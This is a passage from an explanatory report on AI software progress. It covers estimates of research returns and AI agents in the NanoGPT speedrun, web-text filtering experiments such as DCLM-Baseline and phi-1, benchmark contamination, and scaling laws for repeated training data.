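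The contest also measures time rather than FLOPs. METR cites an estimate that a model as good as GPT-2 can be trained about 700 times faster than in 2019 on the same hardware. The FLOPs required fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27 to 41 in total. The remaining factor of about 20 comes from doing the same arithmetic faster on the same chips. The model is also tiny, and each of the two contestants spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute. One said that ideas were the bottleneck, which may not be true of a company testing changes to its largest models.

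### AI agents in the speedrun

AI agents have started contributing to the contest, which gives an early look at how quickly returns diminish for them. On a separate track, contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings, and try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work on this track by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 chip-hours. Claude ended with a record of 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human result of 2,990.

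The agents were good at tuning and combining methods that people had published, including some published while the agents were working. In one phase, Prime Intellect accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, and the agents failed to improve on the baseline. People also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. The 10,000 runs didn't all go toward the last 60 steps, because the agents first had to catch up with the human record.

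METR ran a similar test on the main track, giving each of six AI models up to $10,000 for computing and model use. The models started from record 78, which had a training time of about 86 seconds. When METR repeated the measurements, the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, equivalent to one or two typical human contributions.

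METR then estimated that people would become better value than its agents at a budget of about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the cost of human work, which is uncertain. If people need $10,000 for a 1% gain instead of $2,500, the figure for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400. METR also thinks its agents wasted money on experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

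Agents' returns diminished faster than people's in this test. But each curve describes one AI model, and newer models kept finding improvements at budgets where older ones had stopped. Diminishing returns for today's agents are therefore weak evidence about how much later agents could achieve.

### Estimates of r

Computer vision provides the best data on r. Epoch AI compared the growth in training efficiency for image recognition with the growth in the number of researchers, and estimated an r of 1.4, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought also lists Epoch AI's estimates for other fields: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve problems in formal logic. Most of these estimates are above 1, but they vary a lot. The number of researchers also doesn't reflect how talented they are or how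 much compute they have.

For language models, Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If salaries make up a third of the cost of research and compute the rest, the growth rates for staff and chips given above imply that effort grows about threefold a year. A threefold yearly efficiency gain would make r about 1, and a tenfold gain would make it about 2.1. Published estimates of efficiency growth cover the whole range from threefold to tenfold. This version of r also counts compute as effort, so it doesn't directly show what would happen if the stock of chips stopped growing.

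Davidson and Houlden of Forethought start from the vision estimate and adjust it to describe AI systems doing research on fixed hardware:

| Adjustment | Reason | New r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also produces more capable researchers | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Post-training improves too | 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
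| Multiply by 9/16 | Larger hardware no longer opens up new easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Developers use up some improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of the doubling times found in two studies of image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months, but held ability fixed, which leaves out improvements that work only at larger scales.

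The final r is close to the original only because large adjustments, which are guesses, nearly cancel out. Without the doubling for more capable researchers, r would be about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. Without the factor of 9/16, r would be about 2.1. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a 58% chance that r is above 1.

### When r would fall below 1

In their simulation, r falls in a straight line to zero at the effective limit, losing the same amount with every OOM. If r starts at 1.7 with 10 OOMs to go, it loses 0.17 per OOM and falls below 1 after 4.1 OOMs. More generally, r falls below 1 after a fraction 1 − 1/r of the distance, using its starting value. That is 41% of the way from a start of 1.7, but only 17% from a start of 1.2. For other distances to the limit, the crossing points are:

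| Starting r | Limit 6 OOMs away | Limit 11 OOMs away | Limit 16 OOMs away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 2.5 OOMs | 4.5 OOMs | 6.6 OOMs |
| 1.2 | 1.0 OOMs | 1.8 OOMs | 2.7 OOMs |

The two starting values are not fully consistent. Davidson and Houlden lower r from 1.7 to 1.2 by assuming that developers use up 3 of the 10 OOMs by 2030, which leaves 7. But the simulation then starts with an r of 1.2 and a median of 11 OOMs left. With 7 OOMs left, r would fall below 1 after about 1.2 OOMs instead of 1.8.

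Progress would be fastest when r fell to 1, and would then slow gradually. At the median settings, however, progress accelerates little before that point. When r is 1.2, each doubling of software makes progress only about 3.5% faster. Most of the speed comes when AI takes over the research, which Davidson and Houlden assume makes software progress about eight times as fast.

The simulation gives a 57% chance that AI would make three years of progress within one year, and an 18% chance of ten years of progress. "Progress" here includes developers' recent gains from more compute, so three years of progress through software alone would require six years' worth of software improvement. Allowing time to train each new generation of AI hardly changes the results. Starting earlier, with AI that only partly automates research, raises the chance of ten years' progress to 32%.

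The straight line is a convenient assumption that isn't based on data. Davidson and Houlden say returns could instead stay high until software is within an order of magnitude of the limit, or fall much earlier. The crossing points therefore depend on two guesses, one about the distance to the limit and one about how returns fall along the way.

### Compute for experiments

A fixed stock of chips could run far more AI researchers than there are human researchers today, but it wouldn't provide any more compute to test their ideas. Past estimates of r come from years when compute grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from running more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs used the other 10%.

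Forethought replies that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. It also argues that researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Davidson and Houlden add that growing compute hasn't let companies run more full-scale experiments, because full-scale training runs have grown too. These replies are reasonable for improvements that work at every scale, but less convincing for those whose benefits depend on scale.

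Much depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, AI does 900 times as much thinking as the human researchers it replaces. Under their equation, progress with fixed compute is only 15 times as fast, and they lower this to eight to be cautious. But the equation assumes that more thinking always helps. If each researcher needs a set amount of compute, as each truck driver needs a truck, most of the extra researchers would add nothing. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labor can replace compute, using changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill raised the same problem in 2025 and called for experiments to settle it.

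### How many researchers can work at once

A million researchers might not work a million times as fast as one, even with unlimited compute. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares the problem to improving a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to see the result of each change before planning the next. Similarly, the steps of a training run have to happen in order. Researchers also have to combine their results and avoid duplicating one another's work.

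Forethought's simulation already allows for some of this. In it, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast. But the simulation also assumes that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same percentage, however large the workforce already is. Trammell thinks there is a maximum number of researchers that a field can use at any time, which rises only as people or AI systems invent better ways to divide and coordinate work. The usual results still apply if that maximum rises as fast as the number of AI researchers. If it rises more slowly, acceleration could be slower or might not happen.

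An r above 1 would then no longer guarantee that progress keeps accelerating, though an r below 1 would still mean that it slows. But Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their full records. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed time to work on the NanoGPT problem, to find the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat one another's work. Separate trials with better coordination tools could show how much the tools change that size.

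### When a slowdown would set in

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Trammell and Whitfill, ask whether AI could now keep speeding up its own development without more staff or compute. They calculate that this would require each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, 9% per point compounds to a little over threefold a year, and 15% to about sevenfold.

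On these figures, AI progress still depends on adding people and chips, though the team thinks AI's contribution is growing and could pass the threshold soon. In a METR (2026) note, two members of the team call the calculation "very loose" and say a long, rapid acceleration is still possible.

The team also describes how an acceleration could start and then stall. Suppose two parts of training use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that part's compute to zero, training efficiency would only double. The limit on chip utilization that Byrnes described could have a similar effect, since one part of the software can reach its limit while another is still far from reaching its limit.

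Forecasters disagree about how much efficiency would improve before progress slowed. Erdil and Barnett, whom Forethought cites as skeptics, doubt that a software-driven acceleration would last for more than one order of magnitude of efficiency gains. Under Davidson and Houlden's median settings, progress accelerates for nearly two orders of magnitude, then slows over many more. Both forecasts start when AI can do all of AI research, so neither gives a date for a slowdown.

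Until then, the growth of research effort matters at least as much as r. If r stays the same and effort grows half as fast, efficiency will eventually grow half as fast, even if the limit is far away. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute AI companies spend running AI systems as researchers, so outsiders can't yet measure how fast total research effort is growing.

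## Experiments in which selected data beats more data

Better selection of training text is one result of research effort. Much of the 12-fold saving from newer data in the grid experiment came from choosing better pages from the Common Crawl archive.

### From web archive to training set

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested data selection one step at a time. They started with all Common Crawl data from before 2023, about 200 billion documents or 240 trillion tokens. They then ran 416 experiments, training models on different selections from it with a fixed recipe for each model size.

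The first step is to extract the text of each web page without the menus, advertisements and formatting code. Common Crawl supplies its own extracted text, but stricter extraction programs led to better models. Simple rules then remove spam, repetitive pages and pages in the wrong language.

The next step is deduplication, because the same article or legal notice can appear on thousands of sites. One method reduces each document to a short fingerprint, so that near-copies have similar fingerprints. Another keeps a compact record of the passages it has already processed and drops text that mostly repeats them. The two methods gave almost identical results, and Li and colleagues used the second for their final collection because it scales better to very large archives.

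A classifier then scores the remaining documents. The one that worked best was fastText, a simple program that looks at which words and pairs of words a document contains. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages that had passed the earlier steps. It learned to estimate how likely a document is to belong to the good half, and the team kept the 10% of the remaining documents that scored highest.

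Finally, the developer trains small models on the result, since testing every variation on a large model would cost too much. Li and colleagues compared ten selection methods at several model sizes. Scores at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 412 million and 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion. Small experiments are therefore a good guide to which collection is better over this range, though they don't show that its advantage stays the same size as models grow.

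The table shows how much some of these choices mattered. Each score is an average over 22 tests, rescaled so that random guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Choice | Worse option | Score | Better option | Score | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Common Crawl's own | 20.7 | resiliparse | 24.1 | 1.4 billion |
| Filter after the rules | None | 27.5 | fastText classifier | 30.2 | 1.4 billion |
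| Examples of good text | Wikipedia | 35.7 | Instructions and explanations | 41.0 | 6.9 billion |
| Documents kept | Top 20% | 38.7 | Top 10% | 41.0 | 6.9 billion |

The choice of examples of good text made the largest difference. Wikipedia, a traditional choice, did much worse than a mixture of model-written answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. More elaborate filters also did worse than fastText. Asking a language model whether each document was helpful gave a score of 28.6, and favoring pages that other pages link to gave 26.1, which is worse than using no filter. The team also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use, and "quality" in this work means little more than whatever raises the test scores.

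The final collection, DCLM-Baseline, contains 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the archive. If the documents that passed the classifier were of average length, the earlier steps had already removed about five-sixths of the text.

### Better scores from half the text

Li and colleagues then compared models trained on their collection with other models of about the same size. The last column shows the average across all 53 tests, on the same scale as the 22-test score.

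| Training text | Parameters | Tokens | 22 tests | MMLU | 53 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 7 billion | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3 | 24.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 7 billion | 0.14 trillion | 44.1 | 38.3 | 25.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 7 billion | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama 2's | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 45.8 | 34.1 |
| DCLM-Baseline with code and mathematics | 7 billion | 2.6 trillion | 57.1 | 63.7 | 45.4 |
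| Llama 3's | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 57.6 | 66.2 | 46.3 |

The comparison with FineWeb-Edu is the most direct, because the team trained both models itself. FineWeb-Edu was already carefully filtered. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes it as 1.3 trillion tokens of educational material taken from the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, which comes from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline did slightly better on all three measures with half as much text, so on these tests switching filters helped at least as much as doubling the training text.

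The savings look larger against Meta's Llama models, but they depend on the test. The DCLM-Baseline model trained on 0.28 trillion tokens beat Llama 2 by 5 points on MMLU with about a seventh of the compute, but it only matched Llama 2 across the 22 tests and fell behind across all 53. The larger run came close to Llama 3 on every measure with 6.6 times less compute.

These ratios also overstate the benefit of the better text. Meta trained its small models on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, so the last few trillion tokens added little. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, training on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2.6 trillion (with the slightly larger model) lowers the loss by only 0.037. A developer who balanced model size and data could get the same improvement with about 2.5 times as much compute. For Llama 2, the corresponding factor is about 4 instead of 7. Either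 would still be a large gain from choosing text, but the team also refined the training of its larger model, for example by averaging two versions of it, so the text may not account for all of it.

Selection also narrows what models do well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on DCLM-Baseline are weaker at code and mathematics, which they attribute to their focus on language understanding. Adding Wikipedia, books, research papers and code to older web collections raised the average score on the 22 tests by 1.4 to 2.2 points. Adding the same material to DCLM-Baseline lowered it by 1.2 points, so conventional high-quality sources can reduce the average when the web text is already well matched to the tests.

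The collection is no longer the best available. According to its developers, later projects including Nemotron-CC, WebOrganizer and Olmo 2 built on its methods or benchmark and improved on its results.

### Can selection change the slope?

A filter that doubles the value of each token halves the text needed, whatever the scale. In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues argued that selection could save much more data by making error fall exponentially with the amount of training data rather than as a power law. Cutting an error rate from 3% to 2% might take ten times as much data under a power law, but a few more well-chosen examples could be enough if error fell exponentially.

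Their theory describes a simple classifier that learns to draw a flat boundary between two groups of points. Most random points are far from the boundary, and a partly trained classifier already puts them on the right side, so it learns less from each extra point than from the last. Points close to the boundary remain informative. If the developer keeps only the points closest to the boundary, each additional point can keep adding about as much information as the one before, and error falls exponentially.

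Keeping the hard points only works if the developer starts with plenty of data. With little data, the developer does better to keep the easy points, because the classifier has to learn the rough position of the boundary first. The developer also has to keep a smaller fraction as the pool grows, since the power law returns at any fixed fraction. This kind of selection therefore saves training compute but needs a lot of raw data.

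The ranking also has to be nearly perfect. In practice, the developer doesn't know the true boundary and has to rank the points with a rough estimate of it. If that estimate is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large pool can't reduce the error any further. At 20 degrees, that threshold is 46%.

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on images. On three collections, error fell faster than a power law over the range they tried. But most of the ten methods they compared for ranking ImageNet's images worked poorly, and the best let them discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. Training on the rest would save a factor of about 1.25. ImageNet may be a hard case, because its makers had already removed many uninformative images. In a separate test on a smaller collection, an already trained model adapted with 10% of the images did as well as one adapted with all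 of them.

*Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, a more pessimistic reply from 2023, argues that methods that score each example are generally unsuitable once a developer keeps about 30% of the data or less, and so can't beat the power law. The original theory also predicts that an imperfect ranking eventually stops helping, so the disagreement is about whether anyone can find a ranking good enough to matter.

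The advice to keep the hard examples does not carry over easily to web text. Li and colleagues ranked documents by how well a small language model could predict them, and keeping the most predictable ones raised the score from 27.5 to 29.0. This is probably because the theory assumes every example has a correct label, while the web pages that are hardest to predict include a lot of garbage. None of these experiments shows exponential improvement in a language model.

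### What a classifier filter selects

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that selecting web pages that resemble examples of good text is at best part of how a classifier filter works. They trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with five different sets of good examples, keeping smaller and smaller fractions of the pages. They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of simple science questions, and its loss on the good examples.

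Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter. But for four of the five sets of good examples, the loss on those examples fell at first and then rose. It should have kept falling if the filter were finding text like them. For two of those four sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages did. For the fifth set, which consisted of ARC-Easy questions, accuracy and loss both kept improving.

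The explanation lies in what the classifier computes. An ideal classifier gives each document the score

score = p(good) / (p(good) + p(web))

where p(good) is how common that kind of document is among the good examples and p(web) is how common it is on the web. Suppose that news summaries make up 10% of both the good examples and the web. They score 0.5. If worked physics problems make up 1% of the good examples but only 0.01% of the web, they score 0.99. A strict filter keeps the physics problems and drops the news summaries, even though the summaries are ten times as common among the good examples.

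To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues split one set of good examples into tenths according to the classifier's scores. As they made the filter stricter, the loss on the top tenth fell steadily, while the loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply. They also tried a method that picks web pages to match the mix of documents in the good examples. When the good examples were OpenOrca, a set of model-written answers, this method gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but worse accuracy on the science questions. So the classifier evidently didn't raise test scores by making the training text more like the good examples.

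They conclude that filtering is valuable mainly because it removes bad text, and that small sets of excellent text are more useful for training a filter than for training a model. One of their experiments supports this less strongly than it seems to. A model trained on filtered web text reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on an ample supply of "high-quality" text. But the high-quality text was also filtered web text, the top 20% of pages by one filter. The text that gave the better result was the top 1% by a second filter, which had used the first filter's output as its good examples. The result is good evidence that a strict filter can beat a loose one, but it doesn't show that filtered web pages are better than a large supply of textbooks.

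Another of their experiments suggests that the filter does more than remove noise. They reasoned that a model trained on clean text should predict even the dirty version of that text better than a model trained on the dirty version, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by scrambling the tokens in some documents, but not when they compared text that the classifier ranked as better or worse. They suggest that the classifier's scores are closer to a measure of style and subject matter, and that developers should regard this kind of filtering as a way to match training text to the tests.

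Both explanations are probably right, at different filtering thresholds. Loose filtering removes junk, which improves both the test scores and the loss on good text. Stricter filtering favors text that suits the tests, so scores keep rising while that loss gets worse.

### phi-1 and the benchmark-matching objection

A higher score might mean that a model learned more from each token, or only that its training text was more like the test. Researchers have argued about this since Microsoft released phi-1, a small model for writing Python programs. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. StarCoder, with 12 times as many parameters, solved 33.6%, or 40.8% with a better prompt.

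The team first filtered about 35 billion tokens of public code. GPT-4 rated some 100,000 samples for their educational value to a beginner, and a classifier trained on these ratings chose about 6 billion tokens. Filtering helped even without any model-written training text. On the unfiltered code, a model with 350 million parameters stopped improving at 12.19% on HumanEval, even with about 200 billion tokens of training. On the filtered code, it reached 17.68% with less than 40% as much training. The difference is only nine problems out of 164, so its exact size is uncertain.

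A later stage of training produced the larger gain. The full-sized model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 29% after training on the filtered code and textbooks written by GPT-3.5. Its score rose to 50.6% after further training on 180 million tokens of short Python exercises, also written by GPT-3.5. Each exercise described a function for the model to complete, as HumanEval problems do. To check whether the exercises had exposed the model to the test problems, Gunasekar and colleagues looked for HumanEval problems that closely resembled at least one exercise.

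| HumanEval problems | Number | phi-1 | StarCoder, with better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to an exercise | 71 | 81.7% | 57.7% |
| Not similar | 93 | 26.9% | 29.0% |
| All | 164 | 50.6% | 41.5% |

phi-1's whole lead comes from the similar problems, where it solved 17 more than StarCoder. On the others, it solved two fewer. StarCoder also did much better on the similar problems, so they are easier in general, but that can't explain why phi-1 was ahead only there.

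Gunasekar and colleagues replied in two ways. They removed 40% of the exercises, including some that only vaguely resembled a test problem, and the retrained model still scored 45.1%, ahead of StarCoder. They also had people who hadn't seen the exercises write 50 unusual new problems, and asked GPT-4 to grade the answers. phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. The team described phi-1's score as significantly higher, but its lead was one point, compared with 17 on HumanEval.

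Even if phi-1 only matched StarCoder, the result would be impressive, because by the 6ND rule phi-1 took about 230 times less compute to train. Part of that saving comes from specializing in Python, and the figure leaves out the compute used to train GPT-3.5 and to write the exercises. A handful of examples suggest that phi-1 did more than memorize answers, since after training on the exercises it also became better at using programming libraries that they didn't cover.

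Checking for copied test questions does not rule out inflated scores. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on paraphrased MMLU questions. Its score on the real test rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, and the usual search for matching strings of words missed the paraphrases. The experiment was deliberately extreme, with 16 passes over the entire test. Accidental overlap would have a smaller effect, but it is common. The team found that between 8% and 18% of HumanEval overlapped with collections such as RedPajama and StarCoder's training data, so StarCoder's score may be inflated too.

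New test questions are a better check. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares models' scores on a well-known set of arithmetic problems and on newly written ones. Phi-2, a successor to phi-1, did 6% worse on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a Llama 2 model with over 25 times as many parameters. Familiarity with the test explained some of Phi-2's original score, but most of the score reflected real ability.

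*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that filtering alone also worked for the next model, phi-1.5. A version trained only on filtered web pages beat models of similar size on common-sense reasoning tests, but it was much weaker at mathematics and programming than the version trained on model-written text. It seems that filtering improved general ability and the model-written text taught particular skills.

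### Learning more or matching the test

Copied test questions don't explain DCLM-Baseline's results. When Li and colleagues removed text that matched questions in MMLU and another test, HellaSwag, and retrained the model, its scores rose slightly. Their search could have missed paraphrased questions, but these would have to be unusually common in DCLM-Baseline to explain its lead over other web collections.

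A match in style and subject with the tests is harder to rule out. The classifier's good examples were questions, instructions and simple explanations, and many of the tests ask questions with short answers. The resulting text helped more on MMLU than on the full set of 53 tests, and it helped little with code. Still, with equal amounts of text, DCLM-Baseline beat FineWeb-Edu by 7 points on the average of all 53 tests. The tests cover subjects including reading, common sense and mathematics, and a match to only one of these could not produce so broad a gain.

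Matching data to particular tasks can also be useful. Nait Saada and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Mizrahi and others that deliberately ranks web pages by how close they are to the tasks a developer cares about. If users want a model that does those tasks well, the developer gets more useful ability from the same compute.

But these gains don't add up the way gains from a better learning method do. With a fixed number of training tokens, more text about one subject leaves less for the others, so one training run may not achieve both a tenfold saving on science questions and a tenfold saving on programming. The classifier experiments show a mild version of this. When the good examples were mathematical web pages, the strictest filter lowered accuracy on general science questions, probably because the text had become too specialized. A claimed saving from better data is therefore more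 convincing if the gain also appears on tests that weren't used to choose the filter.

### How many ordinary tokens a better one replaces

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, tried to express the value of quality without relying on tests. They added a quality term to the Chinchilla formula:

L = A/N^a + B/(D^b × Q^g) + E

Q is above 0 and at most 1. In their experiments, it is the fraction of documents that are undamaged, so if a quarter are damaged, Q is 0.75. The exponent g determines how much a fall in quality hurts. When Q is 1, the formula is the same as Chinchilla's. They also suggest a broader definition of Q that accounts for repetition and narrow coverage, but they didn't test it.

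They created the quality levels by adding noise. For language modeling, they took samples of 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens from C4, an older collection of web text. They chose some of the documents and replaced half the tokens in each with random ones. They trained a small model three times for each combination of sample size and quality level, using seven quality levels from 0.5 to 1, for a total of 63 runs. The best fit was b = 0.396 and g = 0.401.

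Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens with a Q of 0.5, and wants to know how many clean tokens would do the same job. The data penalties are equal when

clean tokens = D × Q^(g/b) = 10 billion × 0.5^1.01 ≈ 5 billion

One clean token therefore replaces about two tokens from the damaged collection. At a Q of 0.8, it replaces about 1.25.

The number of tokens a clean token replaces depends on g/b, which is almost exactly 1, so the damaged documents were worth practically nothing, even though half of their tokens were intact. Subramanyam and colleagues, however, interpret a g well below 1 as a sign that models tolerate moderate damage. Their translation experiments did show some tolerance, with a g/b of about 0.7, and a clean token replaced about 1.6 tokens at a Q of 0.5.

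The formula also fits the largest language-modeling runs poorly. With 10 billion tokens, lowering Q from 1 to 0.5 raised the loss by 0.087, but the formula predicts an increase of only 0.050. A clean token was therefore probably worth more than two damaged ones at that scale. The team used only one model size for each task, so the experiments can't show whether larger models are less affected by noise.

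Random tokens are also a poor imitation of bad web text, which is more often dull, repetitive or badly written than scrambled. And because Q can't exceed 1, the experiments measure only the value of avoiding damage. Undamaged C4 text counts as perfect on this scale, but in the tests by Li and colleagues, a model trained on C4 scored 34.2 and one of the same size trained on the same amount of their filtered text scored 41.0.

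## When filtering removes too much

A strict filter leaves a developer with better text but less of it. DCLM-Baseline keeps 3.8 trillion of Common Crawl's 240 trillion tokens, so a 15-trillion-token training run like Llama 3's would have to go through it about four times. A model learns less from repeated text than from fresh text of the same quality. After enough repetition, the developer would do better to loosen the filter and add fresh pages of lower quality.

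A strict filter can also choose the wrong pages. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) found that aggressive filtering of Common Crawl made a GPT-like model worse at many tasks. Gao suspected that the filter's score was only a rough proxy for quality, so selecting hard for the score stopped selecting for quality. A better filter could fix that, but not a shortage of text. Experiments on filters often avoid the shortage. Nait Saada and colleagues, for example, always kept enough pages to train without repetition.

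### What repeated text is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, for as many as 1,500 passes over the same text. They assumed that each pass is worth a constant fraction of the one before, because the model has already learned part of what the text contains. Adding up the passes gives, to a close approximation,

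D′ = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would do the same job. D′ then replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and the best fit was 15.39. Each pass is then worth about 6% less than the last.

| Passes | Worth, in multiples of the distinct text |
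|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.73 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| unlimited | 16.4 |

The first few repeats of a text are almost as useful for training as new text. In one test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion. By the sixteenth pass, a repeat is worth about 40% of fresh text. However many passes a model makes, a data set is never worth more than 16.4 times its size in fresh text.

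When a model is too large for its text, the extra parameters lose value in the same way, but faster, with a second constant of 5.31. A developer short of text should therefore put most of any extra compute into more passes and the rest into a larger model. The team tested this with 25 billion distinct tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOPs. A model with 27% fewer parameters than Chinchilla's rule gives, trained for more passes, reached a lower loss than a model of the size given by the rule.

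The formula accounts for 78% of the variation in loss across 182 runs, compared with 14% if repeated text counts as new. In the formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful, yet the loss of some models started to rise partway through training, including models trained for 44 passes. Muennighoff and colleagues left out some of these runs when fitting the constants.

The constants also come from a single data set, C4. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) treats them as specific to C4 and fits new constants for each data set in its main comparison.

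### Stretching 3.8 trillion tokens

Suppose a developer wants to train a trillion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 trillion tokens, but has only the 3.8 trillion in DCLM-Baseline. Four passes over that dataset would be equivalent to training on 14.2 trillion fresh tokens, which is too few. Six passes would be equivalent to the full 20 trillion, but the developer would have to process 22.8 trillion tokens, 14% more than with fresh text.

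Six passes over the remaining text make up for the missing text, but the model is also too large for the text that remains. By the same fit, 3.8 trillion distinct tokens suit a model of about 194 billion parameters, and a trillion parameters would be only as effective as about 750 billion. The developer needs about nine passes and 1.7 times the compute to reach the loss that fresh text would have given.

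Many developers train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. At DeepSeek V4's ratio of 600, a model with a trillion parameters would need 600 trillion tokens. No amount of repetition would make the filtered text as useful as more than about 62 trillion new tokens. Even with repetition, the developer would need at least 37 trillion distinct tokens, about ten times as many as the filter keeps.

Even the smaller target may be too optimistic, because the 3.8 trillion tokens are not all distinct. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of near-copies rises as a collection grows, from 33% in a smaller version of DCLM-Baseline to 83% in a version built from 20 times as much of the archive. If 83% of the 3.8 trillion tokens were near-copies, and a near-copy were worth no more than a repeat, the collection could never replace more than about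 11 trillion fresh tokens.

These calculations extrapolate the law well beyond the runs it was fitted to, the longest of which processed 900 billion tokens. I would trust the answer for 600 tokens per parameter more than the exact number of passes for 20, because the shortfall at 600 is tenfold.

### The best threshold moves with the budget

If repeated examples lose value, how strictly a developer should filter depends on how long they plan to train. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed this for models that learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs from the web and applied a popular filter that kept the 10% whose captions best fitted the images.

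The filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points when the model trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats. The advantage shrank with further training, and beyond about 450 million examples the model trained on unfiltered pairs scored higher. By then, the model trained on filtered pairs had seen each pair about 35 times, while the unfiltered model had seen each of its pairs three or four times.

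Loosening the filter worked better than dropping it. With a different method of ranking pairs, the team estimated the best share to keep for each length of training:

| Examples processed | Best share to keep |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 million | Top 10% |
| 100 to 350 million | Top 20% |
| Over 350 million | Top 30% |

To get these estimates, Goyal and colleagues divided the pairs into tenths by quality and measured how useful each tenth was and how quickly its usefulness fell with repetition. Fresh pairs from the top tenth were the most useful, but after about four passes they improved the model less than fresh pairs from the fourth tenth. The team could then predict the results for mixtures of tenths without training on the mixtures.

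The exact crossing points probably don't carry over to language models. This kind of training compares each image with the captions of other images, so a pool ten times as large offers a hundred times as many comparisons. The team suggested that a larger pool might lose its usefulness much later, but did not know whether its measurements would hold for a pool 100 times the size.

### Ten passes over the best tenth

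Fang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on text, using DCLM-Baseline and RefinedWeb, a more loosely filtered set of Common Crawl pages that contains DCLM-Baseline and is ten times as large. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave better scores than one pass over RefinedWeb at every compute budget they tried, up to about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOPs.

This depended on increasing weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks a model's parameters toward zero, which makes it harder for the model to memorize its training text. The usual value was best for a single pass through the text, but repeated text needed a higher one. The table shows average scores over 22 tests for models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens in total.

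| Passes over DCLM-Baseline text | Usual weight decay | Doubled weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
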